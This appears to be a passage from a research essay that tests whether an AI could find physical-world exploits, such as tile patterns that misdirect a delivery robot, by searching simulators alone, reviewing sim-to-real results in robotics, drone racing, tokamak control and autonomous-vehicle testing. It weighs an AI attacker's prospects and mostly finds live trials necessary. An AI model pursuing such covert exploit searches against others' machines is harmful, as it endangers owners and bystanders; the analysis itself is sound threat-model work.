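Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but errors from software bugs may not follow one. Sims's collision fault had no effect on most creatures and threw a few into the air. Suppose that one pattern in 500 triggers a bug that adds 50 points to its score. A search of 1,000 patterns then has an 86 per cent chance of including at least one such pattern, and if it does, one of them will almost certainly win. The winner's true merit will be little better than average, because it won by triggering the bug.

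Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. They assume that an option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and study the average true value of options that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that extreme values are not very rare, and true value is much less heavy-tailed, this average falls back towards that of unselected options as the threshold rises, so in the limit the search achieves nothing. If extreme errors are rare enough, as in a normal distribution, and true value has no upper limit, the average keeps rising with the threshold.

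Kwa and colleagues studied the scoring models that companies use to train chatbots, and the scores they measured seemed to have light tails. We can't assume the same of physics simulators. They also note that real errors are probably not independent of true value, and in a simulator this dependence could easily make the problem worse. Sims's swimmers got their extra speed from fast twitching, which his simulator handled badly. A search for extreme effects will often favour high speeds, large forces and sudden contacts, where simple approximations tend to fail.

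### Simulation optimisation bias

Roboticists have a version of the optimiser's curse for policies trained in simulation. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a searcher who doesn't know a robot's exact physical properties and trains it in *n* simulated worlds with different values of these properties. They define the simulation optimisation bias as

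$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \ge 0$$

Here ξ stands for the properties of one world, such as mass, friction and delay, and θ for the settings of the policy. $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the reward those settings earn in that world, and $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ is their average reward over the *n* worlds in the sample. The first term is the best score a search can expect to find in a sample of worlds, and the second is the best average score any policy could achieve over all possible worlds. The bias is never negative, because a policy can always fit chance features of the sample, and it shrinks as *n* grows.

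Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person strapped into a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The person wants to fly as low as possible and can adjust the spring, but doesn't know which planet they are on. The planets differ in gravity, and their catapults have different springs. A setting chosen from 30 simulated launches suits whatever mixture of Mars and Venus came up in those launches, and the researchers still calculated a bias of about 0.9 metres.

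They also tested two simple laboratory machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. Policies trained with only the manufacturer's values for the physical properties solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in all but 2 of the trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pole, even though engineers know the machines' equations well. Policies trained in many varied worlds worked in most cases.

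*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) points out that a searcher can estimate this bias without using the real machine, whereas another measure of transfer requires real trials. But the estimate assumes that one of the possible worlds matches the real machine. If none of the simulated floors are glossy, the estimated bias can be close to zero for a plan that will fail as soon as the robot's camera picks up glare.

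### How small errors add up over a plan

A long plan gives small errors time to accumulate. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far the simulated and real values of one policy can differ. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

$$\big|V - \hat{V}\big| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

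*V* and $\hat{V}$ are the policy's total discounted rewards in the real and simulated systems, when the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The largest possible error in the reward at any step is $\epsilon_R$. The transition error, $\epsilon_T$, is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each possible next state. The lemma requires this sum to stay below the limit in every state.

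Suppose the simulator has the rewards exactly right, the discount factor is 0.99 and the transition error is 0.01, so the simulator assigns half a percentage point of probability to the wrong next states at each step. A policy that earns the full reward at every step has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Under the lemma, the gap can be as large as 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²), or 49.5, which is almost half of that maximum value.

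This is a worst case, and the lemma overstates even that. Lobel and Parr show that the usual proof keeps adding errors after the simulator has misplaced all the probability. Their own limit, which can't be improved, gives a gap of 33.1 for the same numbers. The gap is that large when the virtual robot keeps moving and earns the full reward forever, while the real robot has a 0.5% chance at each step of getting stuck for good. The virtual robot's total is then 100 and the real robot's is 66.9.

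Most policies would do much better than this worst case, because some errors cancel out and a robot can often recover from a mistake. The worst case still matters to a search, because a plan whose errors all happen to help it in simulation is likely to get the highest score. Lobel and Parr also note that the best policy in a simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the limit for a single policy.

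Simulator errors matter much less for short plans. With a discount factor of 0.9, which corresponds to looking about 10 steps ahead instead of 100, the same transition error allows a gap of only 0.43 on a scale of 10. This supports the argument that an AI could protect itself from these errors by choosing short plans, if a short plan can achieve its goal.

A searcher may care less about a policy's exact score than about whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if two models of a system don't rank all policies identically, and neither gives every policy the same score, they must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This holds whenever the searcher can adjust policies continuously, even if the search considers only policies close to the best.

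The reversal may be too small to matter, so the problem is less serious than the title suggests. The paper also calculates how far ahead one can plan without large reversals. In the example above, a searcher that looks no more than about 15 steps ahead cannot get a reversal larger than one step's full reward. At 100 steps, reversals of up to 33 are possible, the same figure as Lobel and Parr's limit.

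### When a flawed simulator saves real trials

A simulator that ranks some plans wrongly could still reduce the number of live trials. Jiang (2018) showed in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* that this depends on the kind of mistake the simulator makes. He proved that a simulator that is wrong about only one action in one state can be useless if the searcher doesn't know where the error is.

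Suppose that exactly one of 10,000 tile patterns sends the delivery robot off course, and the simulator predicts that none will. The simulator is right about 9,999 patterns but doesn't help find the one that works. A simulator that flags only one pattern, and the wrong one, is no more helpful. Once a live trial shows that the pattern fails, the searcher has no other predicted weaknesses to test.

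Jiang's remedy is a simulator that errs on the side of optimism. Its best plan must look at least as good as the best real plan, even after the searcher corrects any number of its mistakes. For the tiles, the simulator must flag the pattern that works but may flag some others too, so it needs high recall but can manage with lower precision. The searcher tries the best simulated plan on the real system, corrects the simulator where it was wrong and searches again. The number of real runs needed depends on the number of mistakes in the simulator, not the number of states and actions.

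The guarantee is still far from practical. Without its constants and logarithms, Jiang's formula gives a billion real runs for a simulator with ten mistakes, a ten-step plan and a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum reward. Practical methods may need far fewer runs, but the formula does not guarantee success on the first attempt.

Jiang also proved that alternating between the simulator and reality is essential. If somebody collects all the real data without regard to the simulator, no method can guarantee a good plan from a similarly modest amount of data, even when the simulator is suitably optimistic. An AI that has only old recordings of the robot is in this position. The result concerns the hardest cases, so the recordings may still be enough in easier ones. But it counts against the fifth premise, that a searcher doesn't need real feedback during the search.

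### Varied simulators and cautious searches

An AI that knew about these problems could test each plan in many simulators with different friction, delays and lighting (domain randomisation), and keep only the plans that work in most of them. A bug or wrong value in one simulator would then rarely decide the result. The AI could also distrust regions where it has little data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a method called MOReL that ends a simulated run whenever it enters such a region, so entering one doesn't improve a plan's score.

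These are good answers to the optimiser's curse, and experiments by Muratore and colleagues show that varied training can work on real machines. But these answers are weaker when all the simulators omit the same thing. If none of the virtual floors has gloss, the simulators will give similar results and the AI will see no reason for caution. Roboticists have used real trials to find out where a simulator is reliable, which an AI working by simulation alone can't do. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) describes a method that combines a few slow but accurate tests on the robot with many fast, partly accurate ones in simulation to learn which behaviours are likely to transfer.

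Caution also makes the search miss real weaknesses. Jiang describes a maze in which the only way to the goal is through a gate. The simulator correctly shows the gate as open but is wrong about what happens just beyond it. A searcher who can only penalise the faulty region will block the gate and lose the route, while one who can correct the simulator will keep it.

Averaging over many simulators has a similar drawback. Suppose a tile pattern works only when the floor's friction coefficient is between 0.60 and 0.62. The AI doesn't know the true value, so it simulates floors with coefficients spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8. The pattern works on only 5 per cent of them, so the search discards it, although it would work every time on a real floor with a coefficient of 0.61. A search that judged each plan by its worst result would score the pattern as a failure. To keep it, the AI would need to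 know the real floor's friction coefficient to within about 0.01.

A cautious search therefore produces a smaller share of false exploits but misses more real ones. This suits an attacker who needs only one exploit, as long as the target has a weakness that appears under a wide range of conditions. But such a weakness is also the most likely to have shown up already in ordinary use or testing, which gives the owner a chance to fix it first.

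## Robots trained in simulation and the real data they still use

Roboticists search simulations much as someone looking for an exploit would, but for useful behavior. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out a control policy on virtual robots, often thousands at once, and adjusts it until it scores well. Engineers then load the policy onto a real machine. If it works there without further training, they call the transfer "zero-shot". Such results are the best evidence for the fifth premise, that a searcher needs no real feedback during the search, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the engineers had already measured.

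### Where robot simulators go wrong

Many of the worst simulation errors occur when objects touch. When a real gripper closes on a cup, the surfaces deform, friction changes with sliding speed, and the cup may alternate between sticking and slipping. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators save computation by treating contact as a few points with a simplified friction law. A virtual cup may therefore stay in a grip that a real one would slide out of. Most simulators also treat a robot's arm as perfectly rigid, although real arms bend and vibrate under load and their joints have some play.

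Motors cause a different problem because a virtual motor usually delivers the commanded force at once, while a real one lags and may not respond to very small commands. A real motor's power electronics add a delay of hundreds of microseconds. The policy's commands also pass through control software, which often has hidden filters. Manufacturers usually restrict access to this software, so anyone without access has to guess what it does.

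Simulated sensors tend to have simpler errors than real ones. Many simulators add a random error of fixed typical size to every reading, whereas real errors depend on light, temperature, motion and the surface in view. Real errors also persist from one reading to the next, so averaging several readings may not remove them. Wear can make earlier measurements of a machine inaccurate. People are even harder to model, and simulators generally represent them as simple figures that follow preset paths. These figures keep walking past a robot that a real passer-by might stop to film.

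### How engineers deal with the gap

The most direct remedy is system identification, in which engineers measure the real robot and tune the simulator to match. They might record how far a wheel turns after each command and set the virtual motor's delay and friction from that. But different settings can fit the same measurements. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a block that resists being pushed because it is heavy, rough underneath or both. A simulator with the wrong combination may predict further slow pushes correctly but be wrong about what happens when the robot lifts the block.

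Domain randomisation trains a policy in many varied simulators because some physical values will remain unknown. Engineers pick a range for each value and hope the real value falls inside it. A range that is too narrow may miss the real value, and one that is too wide may make the policy slow and cautious. Some groups use recordings of the real robot to set the range.

Neither method works well if the simulator's equations are wrong. Engineers can then train a second model on the differences between what the simulator predicted and what the robot did, and use it to correct the simulator. Roboticists have done this for the airflow around fast drones and for soft robot arms. The correction requires real runs, and engineers have little reason to trust it in conditions very different from those runs.

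A robot can also adapt while it works. In a method called rapid motor adaptation, the policy trains with information that only a simulator can supply, such as the exact friction of the ground. The robot then learns to infer the effects of these hidden properties from what it can observe, so it can adjust its movements on real ground without retraining.

Finally, engineers can train one policy on simulated and real data together. Several groups have found that this works better than training on simulated data alone. The policy learns from the real data what the simulator gets wrong, while the simulated data cover situations that would take too long to stage.

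Aljalbout and colleagues combine these ideas in a six-step recipe. The first four steps cover building the simulator and training the policy. The fifth is to test the policy in the real environment, and the sixth is to adjust the simulator based on the results and train again. Real-world trials are therefore a normal part of the process, though some projects get good results the first time.

### Walking robots and racing drones

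Simulation has been especially successful for walking. Aljalbout and colleagues attribute four-legged robots that cross difficult ground, and more recently two-legged ones, to simulators that run thousands of virtual robots in parallel. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on robot hands, says that the approach has led to widespread industrial use of walking robots. Such use is better evidence of reliability than a laboratory demonstration, but it has also given manufacturers many real robots on which to find faults. Walking also tolerates small errors, because if a foot lands two centimetres from where the policy intended, the next step can usually make up for it.

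Racing drones have less room for error. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its policy trained for 50 minutes on one workstation, in a simulator that relied heavily on real flights. The team fitted the simulator's model of aerodynamic forces to motion-capture recordings of flights on the race track, and fitted the battery and motor models to logs from the drone's controller.

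The team then flew an early version of the policy for about 50 seconds. They measured the simulator's errors in modelling how the drone moved and how well it could judge its own position, then retrained the policy with those errors corrected. In tests in a more realistic simulator, three alternatives without such corrections, including one that used domain randomisation, failed to complete a single lap. The team therefore needed some real flight data, but a second round of corrections changed Swift's lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

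Later teams used less real data. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone for arenas without motion-capture cameras, so its engineers had no exact record of its position to use for tuning. The drone was competitive with a champion pilot in such an arena.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a drone with a single camera that beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, though neither drone recorded a time in the final. The organisers of this competition also forbade precise measurement of the track. The team varied most of the simulated drone's physical properties by 40 to 50 per cent during training, instead of using the kind of learned corrections that Swift needed. On the fastest lap, the drone stayed stable even though the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the model by more than 30 per cent.

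Making the policy more robust also made it slower. The team's most reliable policy took about 23 seconds to complete the course and succeeded in 88 per cent of 43 flights. The policy that won the time trial took about 17 seconds and crashed in two of its seven flights.

Real completion times closely matched the simulated averages, but the simulator was worse at predicting crashes. One cause of crashes was an accelerometer that gave wild readings when acceleration and vibration exceeded its limit. Another was a badly placed camera cable that bent during hard manoeuvres and touched other electronics, which corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images in ten recorded flights. The simulator used to train the policy modelled the motors and the airflow but neither of these faults, which the team found by flying.

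The team also kept using real data during the competition. The camera was on a flexible mount, so its angle often shifted after a crash or repair. The team then flew a lap with one of the safer policies and worked out the new angle from the recording.

### Controlling a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes policies trained entirely in simulation to control the 19 magnetic coils of a Swiss tokamak. The policies worked on the real machine without further training. In a basic test, the plasma's outline had a typical error of 0.75 centimetres, within the target of 2 centimetres.

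One policy also kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds. The team notes that recordings contain little or no data on untried plasma shapes, whereas a simulator can model them directly. The result is strong evidence that a search in simulation can find new behaviour that also occurs in the real world.

The simulator still contained a lot of information about this particular tokamak. The researchers measured its delays, sensor noise and voltage offsets, and used past experiments to decide how much to vary the plasma's properties. They reconstructed the starting state of each simulated run from an earlier experiment. They also penalised policies for entering states where they knew the simulator was unreliable. For example, the real power supplies could get stuck when a coil's current changed direction, so training discouraged currents near zero.

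Two other tokamaks have produced similar results. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) reached their targets on a tokamak in San Diego from the first discharge (a single run of the machine). They had taken starting states and noise levels from its earlier discharges. In the first session, heating was stronger than in one policy's reference case, and that policy let the plasma's edge move significantly closer to the wall. For a second session, the team prepared new policies using measured temperature and density profiles in the simulator. The new policies kept the plasma's shape within about 1.5 centimetres of the target.

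*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that took over control of the plasma's height in more than ten discharges on a tokamak in China. Its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as the existing controller's, and it used less coil power. The simulator was based on reconstructions of the machine's own discharges. The researchers also added a simple term that builds up for as long as an error persists, to compensate for the simulator's remaining errors.

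### Humanoids and hands in 2026

Robot hands have proved harder to train in simulation than legs because fingers stay in contact with an object as it rolls and slips, and contact is what simulators model worst. *Closing the Reality Gap* describes a robot hand whose training required simulating touch, calibrating how much force each motor current produced, and allowing for uncertainty about how the motors behaved. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) used both system identification and domain randomisation and still found a significant performance gap. Its better policy reoriented a cube an average of twice before the real hand dropped it.

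Other recent projects vary widely in difficulty. In *HANDFUL* (2026), a robot hand grasps one object and then does a second task, such as pressing a button. *AffordSim* (2026) tests a robot arm trained only on simulated data. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot walks to a table and handles an object. *RESET* (2026) starts from a single demonstration and uses a language model to improve a robot's program over two to eight rounds of simulation. In *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026), a robot moves an ultrasound probe until it shows a chosen view.

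| Source | Real task | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* | Finding four ultrasound views | 400 | 97.5 per cent |
| *RESET* | Eight tasks on three robots with fixed bases | 240 | 88 per cent |
| *Zero-HLM* | Humanoid walking and handling, in varied set-ups | 100 | 69 per cent |
| *HANDFUL* | Five two-stage hand tasks | 75 | 45 per cent |
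| *RESET* | Four tasks on a humanoid | 40 | 33 per cent |
| *AffordSim* | Placing, pouring and hanging (best policy) | 40 | 25 per cent |

A low success rate can result from hard tasks rather than a poor simulator. The tasks in *AffordSim* were hard. The arm did best at placing objects and worst at hanging a mug on a rack, and the policies showed the same pattern in simulation. The humanoid in *RESET* shows a clearer performance gap, succeeding in 84 per cent of simulated attempts but only 33 per cent of real attempts at the same tasks.

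*RESET* also recreated real trials one by one in the simulator to see whether the outcomes matched. On the robot that gave the demonstration, they matched in 95 per cent of trials, but that robot succeeded 91 per cent of the time, so a simulator that always predicted success would have matched in 91 per cent. On another robot, which was not used to build the simulator, the outcomes matched in 90 per cent of trials and the robot succeeded in 76 per cent, so the simulator's predictions were clearly useful there.

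In varied set-ups, the humanoid in *Zero-HLM* scored 69 per cent after training on 800 simulated demonstrations and 23 per cent after training on only 100 real ones. In the standard set-up, with 100 demonstrations of either kind, the results were similar, and simulated training scored 43 per cent. The comparison is better evidence that simulation is useful for producing extra demonstrations easily than that each simulated demonstration is as good as a real one.

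### A fighter aircraft that kept returning to the air

A US military programme relied much more on live trials. In August 2020, an AI system beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. In December 2022, DARPA, the US defence research agency, moved from simulated aircraft to the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the AI systems could fly it from the start and that the team met no major problems. The team did find "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which the programme manager said was to be expected.

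The programme made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The Air Force article *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory says engineers could update the AI with data from one flight and fly it again within hours. Safety pilots were on board throughout and never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

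The number of lines of code changed is a poor measure of how wrong the simulator was, because engineers also change software to add functions, prepare new tests and tighten safety limits. The number of flights is more informative, because even a well-funded team with an excellent simulator and full access to the aircraft considered repeated live flights essential before it trusted the AI to fly close to another aircraft.

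### Why frequent correction makes transfer easier

Suppose the delivery robot has to drive 20 metres down a straight corridor, and an error in the simulator makes it head one degree to the left. If it follows a plan fixed in advance, it ends up 35 centimetres off course. With the same simulator error, if it travels at one metre per second and checks its position against the wall ten times a second, it drifts less than 2 millimetres before each correction.

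The difference is far greater in a tokamak. Degrave and colleagues controlled a plasma in which a small vertical displacement grew at a rate of more than 1,400 per second. Their policy acted 10,000 times a second, so an error could grow by only about 15 per cent between corrections. Without corrections, an error growing at the same rate would increase more than a millionfold in 10 milliseconds. A modestly accurate simulator was enough to train a policy that repeatedly measured the plasma and responded, although no simulator could be accurate enough for a fixed sequence of commands to work.

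Kaufmann and colleagues found that drone-racing methods that followed a precomputed path matched or beat Swift, their own system, under ideal conditions, but were particularly sensitive to errors in the drone's model or its view of the track. In *SUGAR* (2026), a humanoid trained only in simulation could resume its task after someone moved the object it was handling. It needed motion-capture equipment to do this, because a robot can only correct errors it can observe.

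Feedback alone is not enough, since robot hands also use it and still drop things when a cube slips out of reach before the fingers respond. Transfer is easiest when the physics is well understood and small errors do little harm. Physicists know the equations for a plasma in a magnetic field well, and it is usually acceptable for the plasma to be a centimetre out of place. The friction between a fingertip and a plastic cube is harder to calculate, and an error of a centimetre may make the hand drop the cube.

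Many exploits would resemble the fixed plan more than the controller. Someone who lays misleading tiles for the delivery robot has to choose the pattern beforehand, and it will stay the same even if the real camera is slightly higher than the simulated one. An exploit that responds to what the target does could work with a less accurate simulator, but its user would need to observe the target and keep acting on it, which gives the owner more chances to notice.

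### How much "zero-shot" transfer owes to earlier measurements

Only some of these successes required engineers to test their own policies on the real machine during development. Swift needed about 50 seconds of flight with an early policy, and the X-62A programme flew repeatedly, so both count against the fifth premise. The Swiss and San Diego tokamaks support it, because the first policies worked on the real machine and the data behind the simulators came from earlier experiments. An AI with the same recordings and simulator could in principle have trained those policies without any live trial of its own.

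But few outsiders would have such recordings. The tokamak teams had detailed measurements of the target, knew how its power supplies misbehaved and could install their software on its control system. Each policy for the San Diego machine also works with only one arrangement of its coil wiring. The operators can change that arrangement between discharges, so an outsider with an outdated wiring diagram might train the wrong policy even with an excellent simulator.

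Data from the exact target are not always necessary. *RESET* achieved 76 per cent success on the robot that was not used to build its simulator. That robot still collected data about its surroundings just before it acted, using its camera to find the objects. *Zero-HLM* used no real demonstrations of its tasks, but its policy began as GR00T N1.7, an existing general-purpose robot model, so "without real robot data" describes only the additional training. Both projects measured their targets less, and succeeded less often, than the tokamak and ultrasound teams, although the tasks also differed.

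Published successes probably make transfer look easier than it is, since a team whose policy fails on the real robot will usually fix it before writing a paper. The engineers also wanted their policies to stay where the simulator was accurate. Degrave and colleagues could have their policy avoid currents near zero because they had plenty of other ways to control the plasma. Someone looking for an exploit can do the same only if the target has a weakness in the well-modelled region. If the weakness lies in how the power supplies get stuck, they need an accurate model of the behaviour that the tokamak team chose to avoid.

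## Do failures found in simulation recur on real machines?

Engineers who train a robot in simulation can keep it away from behaviour that the simulator models badly, but safety testers search the simulator for situations in which a machine fails. Some then repeat those situations on the real machine. An attacker relying on simulation would have to do the same kind of search, so these tests are the most direct public evidence on the fourth premise, that exploits found in simulation work on the first real attempt.

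### Counting false alarms and missed failures

If someone runs the same test in simulation and in reality, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Real machine fails | Real machine copes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator predicts failure | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP), a false alarm |
| Simulator predicts no failure | False negative (FN), a cause of false confidence | True negative (TN) |

Precision and recall come from these counts, together with a third measure, the false positive rate:

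$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the simulator wrongly flags. It is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is 1 minus the precision. If harmless cases are very common, a simulator that wrongly flags only a few per cent of them can still produce mostly false alarms.

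### A self-driving car and a hesitating pedestrian

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a self-driving car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. They built a digital twin of a Californian test track from laser scans, photographs and location data, and ran the car's own driving software in it. They simulated the encounter 1,294 times, varying the pedestrian's timing. In about 2 per cent of the simulations, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which they counted as unsafe.

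The team then tested seven versions on the real track, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian. Two of the seven had been unsafe in simulation. The car drove each of these four times, and five of the eight runs were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The other five versions had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 runs on the track were also safe.

In the remaining run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, although the simulated distance was 5.85 metres. Two more runs of the same version gave 5.73 and 6.36 metres, close to the prediction. Real results also varied widely for one of the predicted failures. Across its four runs, the closest distance ranged from 2.06 to 6.19 metres, and only two runs were unsafe. Someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, which may have caused some of this variation. An attacker's timing would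 vary too, so even a very accurate simulator might not have shown whether the first attempt would succeed.

Fremont and colleagues studied recordings of the six unsafe runs and tentatively attributed four of the runs to the planning software, which kept switching between giving way and going ahead. The simulator ran the same software, so it could reproduce this kind of mistake without perfect physics. The collision instead happened because the car's perception software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

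Despite the 93.3 per cent figure, the simulator could miss most real failures, because it predicted that almost every version would be safe. Suppose the track results held for all 1,294 versions. About 26 were unsafe in simulation, and about 16 of those would be unsafe in reality. If one in 15 of the other 1,268 were unsafe too, the simulator would have missed about 85 real failures and caught only 16 per cent of the total (its recall). Its true recall is probably higher, because the one unexpected failure came from a version that the team had picked for being close to simulated failures. None of the five runs of versions that were comfortably safe in simulation was unsafe, but five runs are too few to show how rare such failures are.

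The samples were small because track tests are slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day to do about 25 runs. The team concluded that its simulator was good for choosing which tests to run but not accurate enough to guarantee safety by itself.

### A rover on a taped track

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) compared many more cases. It used a small rover that follows a taped track using a neural network to turn camera images into steering commands. A search in simulation produced 600 disturbances intended to make the rover leave the track.

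The researchers tried 60 of these on the real rover. Half had sent the simulated rover off the track. They ran each disturbance once on the real rover and twice in simulation, because the simulator's results varied. Comparing each simulated run with the real one gave 120 comparisons. After every battery recharge, the rover had to complete two undisturbed laps before testing resumed, so that a technical fault would not look like a successful disturbance.

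| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

The real rover left the track in 58 of the 61 comparisons in which the simulated one did, a precision of 95 per cent. The simulation predicted 58 of the 86 real failures, a recall of 67 per cent. Disturbances that caused failure sooner in simulation also tended to cause it sooner in reality, with a correlation of 0.62. This is good evidence that a search in simulation can find failures that recur at the first real attempt. The simulator was much worse at showing that a disturbance was harmless. The real rover left the track in 28 of the 59 comparisons in which the simulated one stayed on it.

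The simulator's 95 per cent precision is less impressive given that most disturbances in the sample worked. The real rover left the track in response to 43 of the 60, so predicting failure every time would have been right 72 per cent of the time.

The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was a U with tighter bends and shorter straights. Sohail and colleagues wanted to test whether the disturbances would work on more than one layout, and they think the tighter bends explain why the real rover usually left the track sooner. They suggest that differences in factors such as friction, lighting and sensor noise may have caused the missed failures. But a harder track could also explain some of them, and it would have raised the precision, because more of the predicted failures occur when the rover fails more often. The study covered only one robot, one neural network and one task.

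### When real failures are rare

An attacker who doesn't know of any weakness might have to search through candidates that rarely work. Suppose only 1 candidate in 1,000 works in reality, and the simulator has the same recall and false positive rate as in the rover study. Of 100,000 candidates, 100 work, and the simulator flags about 67 of them. It also wrongly flags 8.8 per cent of the 99,900 that don't work, or about 8,800, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged candidates work in reality.

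If *p* is the share of candidates that work, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

| Share of candidates that work in reality | Precision with the rover study's error rates |
|---|---|
| 72 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

The error rates are assumed to stay the same, but they might not. The false positive rate comes from only 17 disturbances that didn't work on the real rover. Both rates also depend on how the researchers chose their sample. About 70 per cent of the disturbances their search found worked in simulation, but only half of the 60 they tried on the real rover had worked in simulation. Adjusting the results to match the 70 per cent gives a recall of about 82 per cent and a false positive rate of about 18 per cent.

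In a much broader search, the false positive rate might be far lower because most candidates might be too weak for any simulator to flag. But a search that keeps only the most promising candidates also tends to select those that the simulator wrongly rates highly, an effect called the optimiser's curse, which would raise the rate. If 1 candidate in 1,000 works, then even with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, only about 6 per cent of flagged candidates would work. For a flagged candidate to have an even chance of working, the simulator would have to flag no more than about 1 in 1,500 of the harmless ones.

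An attacker who works by simulation alone could not show that a simulator is this reliable, because that requires testing on the real machine. Even if no false alarms occurred, someone would need to try about 4,500 harmless candidates on the machine to be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate was below 1 in 1,500.

### One simulator with opposite errors

A simulator can raise false alarms about one system and miss real failures in another at the same location. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested two driving systems on a small car and its digital twin. One was a neural network that steered from camera images. The other used lidar, which measures distances with light, and had separate programs for detecting obstacles, planning a path and controlling the car.

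The researchers compared four set-ups. The first was pure simulation. In the second, a real car drove across a real floor while its driving system received simulated sensor data. In the third, called mixed reality, the car used its own sensors and a computer added virtual objects to the data. The fourth was an ordinary real-world test. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

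| Driving system and course | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the difficult course, the camera system always failed in simulation but never in reality, while the lidar system never failed in simulation but failed half the time in reality. In the unfamiliar room, the simulator made the opposite mistake about the camera system. On an easy course, neither system failed in any set-up. An attacker therefore couldn't assume that the simulator's errors for one driving system would be similar for another, or even for the same system in another room.

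The simulator also made large errors in the car's motion, overestimating the distance it would travel by about 30 per cent and making left turns about 45 per cent too tight. These errors did not cause the wrong predictions for the lidar system, which succeeded in all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones when Lambertenghi and colleagues gave it the true positions of the obstacles. It had been failing because its real sensor data were imperfect, whereas the simulated data were too clean. For the camera system, the predictions were probably wrong because the simulated images looked very different from the real ones it had trained on.

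Mixed reality predicted the number of failures correctly every time, but it requires the actual car in the room where it will drive, so an attacker using it would be running a live trial. These results come from small numbers of runs with a small car, and the simulator's graphics were not fully realistic. The researchers expect full-size cars and industrial simulators to have similar problems, though perhaps to a different degree.

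### How rarely researchers compare failures

Few studies compare simulated failures with real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies of automated driving and found 132 that compared simulation directly with reality in some way. Many of these measured something other than failure, such as how closely simulated images resembled real ones or how far a simulated car strayed from the real path. Only 34 of the 235 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 reported whether systems passed or failed a test or how often they disengaged. More realistic images may make a simulator better at predicting crashes, but researchers have to compare simulated crashes with real ones to find out.

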